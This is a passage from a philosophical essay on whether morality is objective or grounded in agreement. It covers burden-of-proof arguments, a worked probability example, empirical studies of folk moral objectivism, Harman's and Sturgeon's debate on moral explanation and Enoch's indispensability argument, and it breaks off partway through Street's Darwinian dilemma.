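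An objectivist might answer that objective moral facts are the best explanation of our experience. Loeb replies that whether moral facts explain anything is one of the main disputes in metaethics. Objectivists can't use this claim to support a presumption in their favor until they win that dispute, and if they won it, they would no longer need the presumption.

Sinclair defends the third step against Loeb, although he thinks presumptive arguments fail elsewhere. We can stop talking about witches without losing much, but nearly every known society has something like morality, and people would lose valuable ways of dealing with one another without it. For instance, moral discussion would be futile if nobody could be persuaded that their opinion was mistaken. Sinclair therefore thinks a theory should vindicate the features that make moral practice useful.

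He doesn't think belief in realism is one of those features. He imagines colonists who all believe in moral realism meeting a people who don't, but who argue about right and wrong in every other familiar way. The two groups could still debate laws and the good life, so moral argument seems to work without that belief.

But a belief's usefulness is poor evidence of its truth, even when the practice couldn't continue without that belief. A village might keep the peace only because everyone believes the magistrate is impartial, even though he takes bribes. Sinclair gives us a reason to prefer theories that let us go on arguing about morality, other things being equal. Loeb is right that this preference doesn't show whether the facts we assume in those arguments exist.

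### Can moral experience vouch for itself?

Julian objects that presumptive arguments are circular, and he explains this with a story about a farmer whose crops keep failing. A shaman tells the farmer to sacrifice goats. The farmer wonders whether she is reliable, and reasons that she has said sacrifices bring good harvests, that sacrifices *do* bring good harvests, and that she is therefore a reliable guide. But he believes in the sacrifices only because she recommended them. Julian thinks people make the same mistake if they reason that moral experience presents flogging as objectively bad, that flogging *is* objectively bad, and that moral experience is therefore a reliable guide to whether morality is objective.

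Objectivists can say that we are entitled to trust appearances without first proving that they are reliable. Michael Huemer holds that in any field, if something seems true to you, you have at least some justification for believing it unless you have grounds for doubt. If we needed independent evidence before trusting any appearance, we would need it for sight, memory and reasoning too. We couldn't collect that evidence without using those same faculties, so we could never trust anything. Huemer thinks the apparent objectivity of morality deserves the same provisional trust.

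Loeb objects that a mere seeming gives no support. If it seems to me that the next lottery number will be even, I have no more reason to expect an even number than I had before. But this example doesn't refute Huemer, because my knowledge of how lotteries work is a ground for doubt. Loeb's better reply is that we could avoid general scepticism with a narrower principle that covers only the senses and memory. Objectivists can fairly ask why the principle should stop there, since it would leave out the intuitions we rely on in logic and mathematics.

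Dworkin supports the default differently. He says nobody can accept a sceptical argument unless its premises seem more plausible to them than the convictions it would make them give up. A visitor who is surer that flogging is bad than she is of any premise in metaethics will therefore keep her conviction. Loeb replies that this describes how people change their minds and doesn't show that their starting beliefs deserve any credit. Dworkin himself denied that his argument showed where the burden of proof lies. The visitor may also be much less sure that flogging is *objectively* bad than that it is bad.

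Julian can accept provisional trust and still resist the conclusion, since he thinks we have grounds for doubt. In his story, the farmer discovers that the supposed shaman is a knitter who wants fewer goats so that she can charge more for mohair sweaters. This gives him a positive reason to distrust her, and nobody has such a reason to distrust sight or memory. Julian offers two reasons to distrust our impression that morality is objective. First, evolution may have favoured this impression whether or not it was true, since people who felt that moral rules overrode their own interests would have made more trustworthy partners. Second, we may misread the experience. We give moral rules priority over our wishes, and other people hold us to them, so the rules feel independent of us even if they depend on all of us together.

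The first reason depends on a claim about human history that needs its own evidence. The second depends on Julian's theory of where moral authority comes from, which objectivists dispute. But if either reason is right, morality would probably seem objective to people whether or not it is, so that impression would do little to support objectivism.

### Two burdens that pull apart

Richard Joyce, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism, distinguishes two meanings of "burden of proof". A theory may have a burden because it conflicts with common sense, or because it has trouble explaining what we observe. In physics, Newton's theory may be more intuitive than Einstein's, but Einstein's explained the observations of the 1919 solar eclipse much better. Joyce thinks there is a similar split in metaethics, where most philosophers assume that common sense favours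 realism, but realists have more trouble explaining what moral facts are, how we know them and why they matter to what we do.

Joyce doubts that common sense places a heavy burden of proof on those who reject objectivism. Ordinary people may have no settled opinion on such a fine distinction, and surveys meant to measure belief in objectivism have often measured belief in absolutism instead. Some habits even seem to count against objectivism. For example, we accept an engineer's word that a bridge is unsafe, but we seem unwilling to defer to experts about what is morally wrong.

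Even clear popular support for one view might not count for much. Most people think that a rock dropped from the top of a moving ship's mast will land well behind the mast, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, physicists give this opinion no weight when they work out where the rock will land. Miranda Rojas (2023), in *Carga de la prueba, intuiciones metaéticas implícitas y objetivismo moral*, argues that objectivism doesn't depend on what any group believes, so psychologists can't undermine it by finding that few people hold it. By the same reasoning, objectivism gains no support if many people hold it. This is also true on the actual-agreement account, where flogging is bad because of a standard the village accepts about flogging, so the villagers would not make badness objective by unanimously believing that it is.

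Joyce adds that critics can meet this burden of proof by explaining why people would believe in objective morality even if it didn't exist. If the evidence supports their explanation, contradicting common sense no longer counts against them, because their theory predicts that people will find it hard to believe.

Objectivists and intersubjectivists both have something to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Does either moral realism or moral anti-realism explain the phenomena better*, Harman challenged everyone who believes in moral facts to say how those facts relate to the non-moral facts that seem to explain everything we observe. Intersubjectivists who believe in moral facts have to answer him too. They can explain fairly easily where moral demands come from, since practices and institutions plainly exist, and how we know about them, since we can ask people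 what they accept. They find it much harder to explain why those demands should bind someone who rejects them.

Counting the burdens on each side doesn't settle the matter either, because a theory might explain five features of morality while its rival explains only two, and those two might matter most. Joyce concludes that attempts to establish who has the burden of proof are as indecisive here as they generally are in philosophy.

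### Does simplicity favour agreement?

Intersubjectivists may hope that simplicity will break the tie. If the villagers' attitudes and rules, which everyone agrees exist, are enough to explain their moral judgements, objective moral facts seem unnecessary. Julian gives the example of a villager who once thought that Helen had the right to rule because she descended from the village's founder, but who now thinks that birth is an arbitrary basis for power. We can explain this change by saying that the villager weighed two moral beliefs and kept the one she found more convincing, even if it felt to her like a discovery.

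This counts against irreducible moral facts more than against objectivism in general. A naturalist such as Railton adds no new kind of thing to the world, because he identifies moral facts with facts about people's interests, and everyone already believes that people have interests. He still has to defend that identification, but an intersubjectivist who says that being bad *is* being condemned by an accepted standard has to defend his own.

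Appeals to simplicity can also count against intersubjectivism. Error theorists and expressivists can accept the same attitudes and rules without adding moral facts. If the simplest theory were always the best, their theories would be better than intersubjectivism. Intersubjectivists must therefore justify including their moral facts, as they ask objectivists to do. Conditional accounts are even less simple because they add facts about hypothetical agreement.

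Simplicity may also favour objectivists in one respect. Stephen Finlay argues that realists can use one account of truth and logic for claims about both tables and morality, while their opponents need either a special account for morality or a new account for everything. Sinclair replies that people use "true" and "fact" the same way in both cases, and that philosophers may reasonably explain practices differently when they serve different purposes. Intersubjectivists hardly need this reply, because "the diamond costs $1,000" is true in the same sense as "the diamond is made of carbon".

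### An example with invented numbers

Probability helps show how much the appearance of objectivity could support objectivism. Suppose objectivism and an agreement account are the only possible views, and we start by giving each a probability of 0.5. The evidence is our sense that moral demands bind us whether we like them or not. We multiply each view's starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if that view were true, then divide each result by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

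Say that the felt authority has a probability of 0.9 if objectivism is true and 0.8 if the agreement account is. The probability of objectivism becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

Objectivism predicts the evidence very well, but the evidence barely supports it because the rival view predicts it nearly as well. If the probability of the evidence under the rival view were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the result would be 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, and the same experience would be substantial evidence for objectivism.

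So the important question is how likely people would be to feel this authority if morality depended on agreement. Julian's two grounds for doubt are reasons to think the probability is high. An objectivist could argue that it is low because people usually recognise rules that people made, such as the rules of basketball, and don't feel that these would bind them whatever anyone thought. Nobody knows the true probability, but historical and psychological evidence could help us estimate it.

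Someone might give objectivism a starting probability of only 0.4 because they think the agreement account is simpler. The same evidence then raises that probability to about 0.43 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. In this example, a modest preference for simplicity matters less than how well each view predicts the evidence.

### What each side must establish

An objectivist must show that something is bad and that its badness is objective. Arguments against the actual-agreement account help with the second claim, but an error theorist can accept all of them and still deny that anything is bad. Objectivists must also explain how we could know such facts, since otherwise we would have no reason to trust our opinions about what is bad.

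A defender of a conditional-agreement account must show that people would agree under the stated conditions, or that they do stand in the relationships the account requires. The defender must also explain why those conditions are the right ones without relying on a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks. Finally, the defender must explain why the result binds people who refuse to take part.

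Neither intersubjectivists nor objectivists can win just by refuting the other side. Suppose we add error theory and expressivism to the example and give all four views a starting probability of 0.25. Suppose also that the probability of morality feeling authoritative is 0.9 if objectivism is true, 0.8 if the agreement account or error theory is true, and 0.7 if expressivism is true. That feeling then raises the probability of objectivism only from 0.25 to about 0.28. If somebody then refuted objectivism completely, the agreement account would have a probability of about 0.35, the same as error theory and only slightly more than expressivism, at 0.30.

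Defenders of the actual-agreement account must show both that people agree and that their agreement makes something bad. They have the easiest evidence to collect, but it supports only the first claim. If a careful survey finds that 95 per cent of the villagers accept a standard that condemns flogging, an objectivist may take this as a sign that the villagers have recognised a fact, an expressivist that they share an attitude, and an error theorist that they share a mistake. The defenders therefore need a separate argument that the villagers' acceptance *makes* flogging bad.

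## Whether ordinary people treat morality as objective

The presumptive argument for objectivism assumes that morality seems objective to ordinary people. In *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) note that philosophers have mostly supported such claims with introspection or observations from their own classrooms. Psychologists have now asked ordinary people in several dozen studies, and the answers depend heavily on which acts the researchers ask about and which options they offer.

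### Goodwin and Darley's experiments

Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley ran the best-known early study, *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008). Pölzler's *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (2016) reports that 50 people took part in the first experiment and 66 in the second. They read statements, for example that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. In the first experiment, participants said whether each statement was true, false or "an opinion or attitude". In the second, they said whether there could be a correct answer about whether it was true.

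Goodwin and Darley then told participants that someone else in the study sharply disagreed with them about a statement. Participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither was mistaken, or that they themselves might be mistaken. Goodwin and Darley concluded that people see "a strong objective component" in their core ethical beliefs.

About 70% of answers to the disagreement question implied that one person was right and the other wrong. But by Pölzler and Wright's reading, almost 30% of answers to this question and almost 50% on the truth measure chose the option that Goodwin and Darley had coded as subjectivist. Pölzler gives separate figures for the two truth questions, 62% in the first experiment and 47% in the second, so "almost 50%" fits only the second.

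Answers also varied from one issue to another. Many participants thought there was a truth about robbing the bank but not about abortion, assisted suicide or stem cell research. In the first experiment, 37 of the 50 people said there was a truth about some issues but not others, as did 65 of the 66 in the second. Psychologists call this mixture metaethical pluralism.

The answers that Goodwin and Darley counted as objectivist may not have been objectivist. Someone who thinks that a village's standards make flogging bad can say it is *true* that flogging is bad, just as a lawyer can say it is true that parking here is illegal. An error theorist can say that every statement calling something bad is false. The disagreement question has a similar problem, because both parties seemed to be students at the same university. If their community's standards settle what is bad, one of them is wrong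 about those standards.

But the coding could also make people look less objectivist than they were. Goodwin and Darley counted "it could be that you are mistaken" as a subjectivist answer, yet a modest objectivist should be willing to give it too. Someone who thinks that badness doesn't depend on her opinion has more reason to think her opinion might be wrong.

### Disagreements between cultures

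Making the two parties belong to different communities can improve the disagreement question. In 2004, Shaun Nichols asked participants about John and Fred, two characters from different cultures who disagree about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. Pölzler reports that in five experiments, between 22% and 42.5% of participants answered that neither man was right in an absolute sense, while most sided with one of them.

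Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) asked participants about moral disagreements between two judges, and varied how different the judges' ways of life were. In one scenario, a man tests his new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. One judge thinks this is wrong and the other thinks it is permissible. Participants rated their agreement with "At least one of the judges must be mistaken" from 1 to 7. The average was 5.4 when both judges were American, 4.4 when one came from an isolated people in the Amazon, and 3.2 when one was an alien whose species cares only about making things into pentagons. Sarkissian and colleagues inferred that people move towards relativism once they seriously consider very different ways of life.

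Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants had pictured the judges as judging different acts. Someone from the Amazon might suppose that the stabbing was part of a ritual and that the passer-by had agreed to it. They repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and got a similar decline, from 5.8 to 4.9 to 4.3. They also asked whether participants had assumed that the second judge knew the victim didn't want to be harmed, and agreement fell from 5.7 for the American judge to 4.5 for the Amazonian and 3.4 for the alien.

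The assumptions changed along with the answers, but this doesn't show that they caused the change. Ratings were still lower when the other judge was an alien or Amazonian, even after Sousa and colleagues controlled statistically for two of the assumptions. So they ran a second study, with 244 people, that told participants explicitly that the victim was innocent and was stabbed against their will. Participants could also answer that only the judge who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. This time 82% said that only the judge who condemned the act was correct when the other judge was American, 74% when he was Amazonian and 53% when the judge was an alien.

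The alien in that study couldn't feel pain, so it might not have understood why stabbing matters. In a third study, with 238 people, Sousa and colleagues therefore varied what the alien understood. When it felt no pain but knew that people find being stabbed painful and undesirable, 70% said that only the American was correct. When it felt no pain and didn't know this, only 48% said so. This is good evidence that the alien's ignorance caused much of the drop in the original experiment.

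Sousa and colleagues think people treat harm as objectively wrong when they see it as unjust. To test this, they asked 254 people whether certain acts were "inherently wrong", meaning wrong regardless of the prevailing cultural norms. All the acts took place in an invented Amazonian society that accepted them. When a father suffocated a healthy child because he found it unattractive, 92% agreed that this was inherently wrong, but only 37% did when the child had a deadly, contagious disease. When an elder stabbed a young man in the arm to show his power, 81% agreed, but only 47% did when the stabbing was punishment for a robbery.

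The punishment case resembles our village's floggings. The other 53% may think that stabbing a robber is permissible whatever anyone believes, not because the society approves of it. That view is as objectivist as thinking the stabbing wrong. The high figures for unjust harm are more informative, because they show that most of these participants didn't think a community's acceptance determined whether the harm was wrong. That counts against the actual-agreement account as a description of how they think.

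People who say that an act is wrong independently of *prevailing* norms are not necessarily objectivists. Someone who thinks an act is wrong if well-informed people with an equal voice would reject it could give the same answer. So could someone who thinks that only their own conscience makes an act wrong, although Sousa and colleagues say that no subjectivist could choose it.

### Absolutism mistaken for objectivity

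This problem affects most questions about disagreement. They test whether people think a moral claim can be true for one group and false for another, which is what absolutists and relativists disagree about. Suppose a village accepts flogging and a visitor's community condemns it. The table shows what different views imply about whether at least one side must be mistaken.

| View | Two villagers disagree | The visitor and a villager disagree |
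|---|---|---|
| Badness is objective and the same for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Idealised contractors determine what is bad, as Milo held | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing is bad, as error theorists hold | Yes | Yes |
| Each community's standards determine what is bad for it | Yes | No |
| Each person's opinion determines what is bad for them | No | No |

Replacing one of the two villagers with a visitor separates people who hold the actual-agreement account from objectivists, but it doesn't separate objectivists from Milo's followers or error theorists. To do that, researchers would have to ask what *makes* flogging bad, or whether it would still be bad if everyone's attitudes, including those of idealised contractors, were different, and few people have ever thought about that.

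Larger surveys can have the same flaw. IAI's *Studies reveal the real political divide is over the nature of morality* describes data from 59 countries in which conservatives tended to be absolutists and liberals relativists. Conservatives were more likely to agree that morality consists of basic human principles "that do not vary across societies". But an intersubjectivist could also agree with that, if they think all human beings would accept the same principles under fair conditions. Sousa and colleagues illustrate the difference between universal and objective claims with someone who holds that it is wrong for *any* radio station to play Britney Spears, but admits that this rests only on their own distaste.

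Zijlstra's *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measure* provides some evidence that believing moral truth is independent is distinct from believing it is universal. Zijlstra found that answers to twenty items about ethics formed three clusters: belief that moral truth is independent, that it is universal, and that it is divine. People who scored higher on universal truth tended to be more punitive towards those who break norms, while people who scored higher on independent truth tended to be less punitive. A survey that treats these two beliefs as one would miss this difference.

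### Letting people choose between theories

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to solve these problems by explaining the options. They taught participants the difference between a moral judgement and a claim about the nature of morality, then tested whether they understood it. They recruited 172 people, some online and some from an American college, and kept 117 after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or copied explanations from Wikipedia.

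Some tasks concerned morality in general, such as choosing between descriptions of theories, or between metaphors that described moral facts as "discovered", "divine commandments", "cultural inventions", "individual inventions" or "illusions". Other tasks concerned ten specific statements, including ones about abortion, adultery and Martin Luther King. In the disagreement tasks, Pölzler and Wright first asked about two people from the same culture. If a participant said that one of them was wrong, the researchers asked the same question about people from different cultures.

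Pölzler and Wright count every view as anti-realist except objectivism and the view that God's will determines what is right. By this definition, 77% of answers on the general tasks and 89% of answers on the particular statements were anti-realist. No participant was consistently realist, and half were consistently anti-realist.

The anti-realists didn't agree on what moral truth depends on. On the general tasks, 36% of all answers were that it depends on the culture, and 25% that it depends on the individual. On the particular statements, these figures were 24% and 42%. Many participants gave both kinds of answer, and one wrote that morality depends on "a person's personal opinion and the culture they grew up in". Pölzler and Wright call this combination anti-realist pluralism.

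They also showed that the results depend on the scoring. When they followed many earlier researchers and counted as a realist anyone who said that one of two people from the *same* culture was wrong, the share of realist answers on the particular statements rose from 11% to 40%. How researchers classify answers that appeal to God's will also affects the results. In their review, Pölzler and Wright put the share of nonobjectivist answers in this study at 87% and 92%, apparently because they count such answers as nonobjectivist.

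Pölzler and Wright's results are hard to reconcile with those of Sousa and colleagues, but the two teams asked about different things. None of Pölzler and Wright's ten statements concerned murder or rape, which they accept may have lowered the number of realist answers. Their participants were also unusually attentive Americans who had just received instruction. Most tasks offered four anti-realist options and only two realist ones, which could skew the results toward anti-realism if people chose carelessly.

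The answers also changed a good deal with the wording. When participants chose between descriptions of theories, only 7% picked the theory that an act is wrong if you yourself believe it is. When they considered two people from the same culture who disagreed, 47% said that both were right because individuals' beliefs determine moral truth. 53% chose "cultural inventions" as the best metaphor, but only 27% endorsed the theory that an act is wrong only if most people in the culture believe it is. People with a settled view probably wouldn't answer so differently from one task to the next.

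Some participants may have been explaining where moral *beliefs* come from. An objectivist can agree that people's views about flogging depend on the culture they grew up in, just as their views about medicine do. Participants also couldn't choose a conditional-agreement account, on which moral truth depends on how people would respond under suitable conditions. Pölzler and Wright left out such accounts, expecting few ordinary people to hold them. They may be right, but they didn't test this.

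### Looking for implicit beliefs

In reply to all these studies, Enoch and Brink argue that we should look at what people's moral practice commits them to, not at what they say when a researcher asks them about metaethics. Someone might call morality subjective in a questionnaire and then argue about abortion as if there were a fact to get right.

Wagner, Pölzler and Wright (2021), in *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions*, tried to measure such hidden commitments with an implicit association test, which times how fast people sort words into categories. In the test, 213 American participants sorted phrases such as "injustice" and "being honest" (morality), "table manners" (social convention) and "conducting measurements" (science). They sorted faster when morality shared a response key with convention than when it shared one with science. The average score was 0.52, where zero means no difference.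 When personal preferences such as "favorite food" replaced conventions, the average was 0.37.

Wagner and colleagues expected participants in a sorting test to associate the words "rape" and "genocide" with science, but participants associated these with convention and preference too. Yet when the same participants were asked directly whether the question "Is raping a woman wrong?" has an objective answer, 67% of answers were objectivist, compared with 22% for the duty to help the needy. Across all the direct questions about morality, 39% of answers were objectivist, compared with 16% for social conventions and 11% for preferences. Participants' scores on the sorting test did not correlate with their answers to the direct questions.

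The sorting test is weak evidence about objectivity. People might link morality with table manners only because both concern how people treat one another, which measurements don't. Wagner and colleagues admit this and suggest treating the scores, for now, as signs of which groups of words seem related. People may also have misunderstood the direct questions. On the one that used metaphors, only 68% of answers about science were objectivist, even though one of the two scientific questions was whether water is H2O. If that many people misunderstood the question when it was about science, some of the 61% of moral answers that weren't objectivist are probably misunderstandings too.

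In *Are People Implicitly Moral Objectivists?* (2021), Zijlstra followed Enoch more closely by turning his three thought experiments into survey questions. Overall, the results supported the opposite conclusion, that people are objectivists. For one question, participants imagined that our attitudes and customs were quite different and judged whether a moral claim would still hold. This question bears more directly on objectivity than the sorting test does, but an intersubjectivist can also answer yes by thinking of what people *should* accept under fair conditions, whatever they happen to believe.

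### Agreement and tolerance

Most participants in these experiments were American, but the main pattern isn't limited to the United States. In *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Beebe and colleagues (2015) found that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants showed very similar patterns in treating ethical statements as objective. In all three groups, people's answers depended on their age, how strongly they held an opinion and how much their society agreed about the issue.

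People who think that others agree with them become more likely to see a moral view as objective, according to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of research on strongly held moral views. An objectivist can explain this finding, which might seem to favour intersubjectivism, by saying that people use agreement as evidence, as they would if a hundred jewellers all called a stone a diamond. A consistent believer in the actual-agreement account wouldn't reason this way. She would think that flogging is bad because her village condemns it, and that this makes its badness intersubjective however many villagers agree.

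Another explanation is that people use these answers to show how they feel about disagreement (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025, *Signaling (in)tolerance*). In the paper's first study, 210 Americans read a statement about moral disputes by a man called John. Half read that there can be at most one correct answer, and half that each side can be correct by its own standards. Those who read the second, relativist statement thought John was more tolerant and empathic, had a better character and would make better company. In a second study, people also judged objectivists to be more serious about morality.

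If Moss and colleagues are right, someone who says "they're both right" about abortion may mean that she doesn't want a fight. People might be more willing to insist on a single correct answer about issues such as murder because hardly anyone will take offence. In a fourth study, participants changed their answers when asked to give the ones that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But in a fifth study, merely telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. So people can use these answers to make an impression, but it isn't clear how often they do in an anonymous survey.

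### Deferring to moral experts

Joyce noted that people accept an engineer's word that a bridge is unsafe but seem unwilling to defer to experts about what is wrong. "Flogging is bad. I can't see why, but a professor told me so" sounds stranger than the same remark about an unsafe bridge. If badness is an objective fact, some people are presumably better than others at discovering it, and it seems the rest of us should sometimes take their word.

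Objectivists can explain the reluctance to defer in several ways. We can check an engineer's record by seeing which bridges fall, but we have no similar test for a professor of ethics. We may also want to understand why flogging is bad, so that we can explain ourselves to the debtor and know what to do in the next case. And people are reluctant to defer even on some questions they clearly regard as objective. Nearly everyone thinks there is a fact about whether God exists, but hardly anyone settles the question by asking a professor.

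People's reluctance to defer to others about morality is at least as hard to explain on the actual-agreement account. If badness depended on the village's standards, a newcomer could find out whether flogging was bad by asking a well-informed elder, as she might ask a lawyer whether it was legal. Yet it would sound just as strange for her to say that flogging must be all right because the elder told her so. Expressivists can explain this more easily, since nobody can adopt an attitude just by learning that an expert has it. But the evidence is only an impression of how people behave, and there are many exceptions, such as children who defer to their parents about right and wrong and the many religious people who defer to their clergy.

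### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers seem more sympathetic to realism than most participants in these experiments. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards anti-realism. Philosophers know the arguments and are less likely to misunderstand the question, so their opinion deserves some weight.

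But the survey asked about "moral realism" without defining it. A philosopher who uses the term as Sayre-McCord does could believe that a society's code determines the moral facts and still answer "realism". The 62% may include intersubjectivists, so it may overstate the share of philosophers who are objectivists.

### From what people believe to what is bad

Pölzler and Wright think that if people's intuitions create a presumption in favour of any view, it should be anti-realism. Their results weaken the claim that everyone starts out as an objectivist. But the participants they count as anti-realists include people who think culture determines what is bad, people who think individuals do, and people who think nothing is bad. None of these views received a majority of answers, so the results don't create a presumption in favour of intersubjectivism in particular.

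Surveys are better evidence about what moral words mean. If competent speakers regularly use "wrong" for acts that they think would be wrong whatever anyone believed, they are probably claiming, at least in part, that those acts are objectively wrong. That would support the objectivist's account of moral language, but error theorists accept this account and add that the claims are false. Pölzler and Wright suspect that the meaning varies with the subject, so that people who say "murder is wrong" are claiming an objective fact, while people who say "smoking in public places is wrong" are not. If so, philosophers are mistaken to generalise from one kind of example, as many have done from murder and torture.

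Popular opinion is evidence that badness is objective only if we have reason to think people are good judges of the matter, and there are signs that they aren't. In experiments that Pölzler and Wright review, people gave more objectivist answers after researchers made them feel disgust or reminded them of death, and when they had a stronger desire to punish. These influences would have the same effect whether or not objectivism was true. These experiments may not all replicate, but if they do, they count against trusting anyone's untutored opinion, including the opinion that morality is relative.

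On a conditional-agreement account, people's beliefs about objectivity could matter less directly. Suppose the villagers accept flogging only because they think its rightness is an objective fact their ancestors discovered. If there is no such fact, fully informed villagers would know this and might no longer see any reason to flog debtors. A survey could show whether the villagers believe in the fact, but not whether it exists or what they would agree to if they stopped believing in it.

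## Whether moral facts are needed to explain anything

We can ask whether we need moral facts to explain what we observe, instead of asking what people believe about them. In 1977 Gilbert Harman argued that we never seem to need them.

In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, Harman compares two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately thinks that this is wrong.

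We explain the physicist's thought that a proton was there by citing the physicist's training and the proton, which caused the trail. If the training explained the thought equally well without the proton, the thought wouldn't be evidence of a proton. We explain the other observer's thought that the act was wrong by citing the children, the petrol, the cat and the observer's moral sensibility, which may come from upbringing. Harman thinks that saying the act really was wrong adds nothing to this explanation.

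He accepts that people can, in a sense, see that something is wrong, and that a moral principle might explain why it *is* wrong to burn the cat. But the principle doesn't seem to explain why anyone *thinks* it is wrong. Even if the children burn the cat precisely because it is wrong, their belief that it is wrong is apparently what explains their behaviour.

Harman's challenge needs a principle connecting explanation with evidence. Schechter argues in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* that the principle can't be that we know a fact only if it helps explain our belief in it. Someone who sees a pot on a hot stove can know the water will boil, although the future boiling doesn't explain the belief. Schechter proposes, roughly, that we lose any initial justification for believing in a kind of fact once we have good reason to think the best explanation of our evidence doesn't include facts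 of that kind. If he is right, people who provisionally trust their moral impressions, as Huemer recommends, can't ignore Harman's challenge. They could reply that the wrongness of burning the cat is itself part of their evidence, but error theorists would deny that.

Harman left open the possibility that moral facts exist. Facts about the average American don't explain anything we observe about a particular American, but they exist because they are made up of facts about particular Americans. Moral facts might be made up of other facts in the same way. But nobody has defined wrongness as precisely as we can define the average American.

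### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts explain many things. He proposed a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out in a handout. If a fact is irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened without it. But Hitler would not have ordered the Holocaust if he hadn't been depraved. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly. And if the children had not been treating the cat wrongly, the observer would not have thought they were.

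These answers depend on the principle that two acts alike in every natural respect can't differ in badness. So to imagine that the children weren't acting wrongly, we have to imagine them doing something else, such as stroking the cat. The test doesn't always support moral facts. An observer who disapproves of whatever children do would have condemned the stroking too, so the wrongness of burning the cat wouldn't explain that observer's judgement.

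Harman might instead compare a case in which the children still burn the cat but it isn't wrong. The observer would presumably still have condemned them. Sturgeon accepts this, but he argues that protons fail the same test. If physicists were badly wrong about what causes vapour trails, a physicist who saw one would still have thought that a proton caused it.

That reply shows that all observation depends on background assumptions, but not that moral assumptions are as well supported as those of physics. Physicists can check theirs by predicting, for example, how a trail will bend near a magnet. Objectivists need a comparable reason to think the features they call wrong really are wrong.

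Schechter also objects that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania seem to explain what he did without any mention of depravity. Similarly, the suffering that slavery caused may explain why people opposed it. If these explanations work just as well, they are better because they assume less.

A more specific explanation doesn't always make a more general one irrelevant. In an example from lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a pigeon pecks at a crimson dot, and the crimson colour was enough to make it peck. But if the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet dot, "because it was red" explains the pecking better than "because it was crimson". Similarly, "because it was unjust" might explain why debtors rebel against flogging, branding and the seizure of their children, while a description of any one punishment would not explain all three.

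This supports moral facts only if injustice explains the rebellions better than any non-moral feature that the punishments share. The severe suffering they cause to people who have no say might explain the rebellions just as well. A naturalist could answer that injustice *is* something of this kind, in which case it does explain the rebellions. But the rebellions don't show that the naturalist has identified injustice correctly.

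Sturgeon's examples help believers in irreducible moral facts even less, since they usually deny that such facts cause anything in the natural world. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, advises them to stay open to the idea that moral properties are causes. If they accept it, they would have to say what those properties cause that natural features don't.

### Enoch's argument from deliberation

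David Enoch thinks we can have good reason to believe in irreducible moral facts even if they explain nothing. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, he argues that we need such truths for deliberation, much as some philosophers argue that we should believe in numbers because science can't do without them. His argument is about *normative* truths, which include all truths about what we have reason to do. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, gives Enoch's later version as follows:

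1. If we need something for a project that we can't give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. Deliberating about what to do is a project that we can't give up.
3. We need irreducibly normative truths in order to deliberate.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Enoch means that we can't give up a project if abandoning it would be impossible or irrational. We need something for a project if, without it, we would have no reason, or much less reason, to engage in the project. Suppose the magistrate is deciding whether to flog a debtor or take part of his next harvest. Her deliberation makes sense only if she assumes that there is an answer to what she should do.

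The obvious objection is that needing something isn't evidence that it exists. A shipwrecked sailor may need to believe that land is near to keep rowing, but that doesn't make land any more likely to be there.

Enoch answers that scientists are in a similar position. They infer that electrons exist because electrons are part of the best explanation of what scientists observe, though nothing guarantees that the world has good explanations. Enoch thinks this method is justified because we can't give up trying to explain things and have no other way to do it. He asks why the same kind of justification isn't good enough for deliberation.

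Worsnip answers that Enoch has defended a *method*. Inferring the best explanation is part of explaining things. But when the magistrate decides what to do with the debtor, she doesn't reason, "I am deliberating, so normative truths must exist." Only philosophers reason that way, and they could stop without giving up deliberation. So even if we are justified in using methods we can't do without, that doesn't support Enoch's first premise as it applies to deliberation, though Worsnip doesn't claim the premise is false.

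Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair the argument by replacing deliberation with inquiry. She argues that creatures like us have to believe in irreducible normative facts to inquire successfully. Since successful inquirers find out the truth, this ties the belief more closely to truth than Enoch's version does. It would still take a further argument to get from facts about how we should inquire to the badness of flogging.

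Enoch's argument has a similar gap. Even if there are irreducible truths about what we have reason to do, they might all concern prudence.

Intersubjectivists can also question the third premise. A driver who has just arrived in England may deliberate about which side of the road to drive on. She assumes there is a right answer that her own choice doesn't create, and a local convention is enough to provide one. Enoch could reply that she must also assume she has reason to follow the convention, and that this reason can't come from the convention itself. The dispute then returns to where the authority of an agreement comes from.

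### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unsupported because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives one of the best-known arguments of this kind. Her target is realism about value, by which she means the view that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

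1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is related to the independent truths about value or that it isn't.
3. If it isn't, most of our value judgements are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
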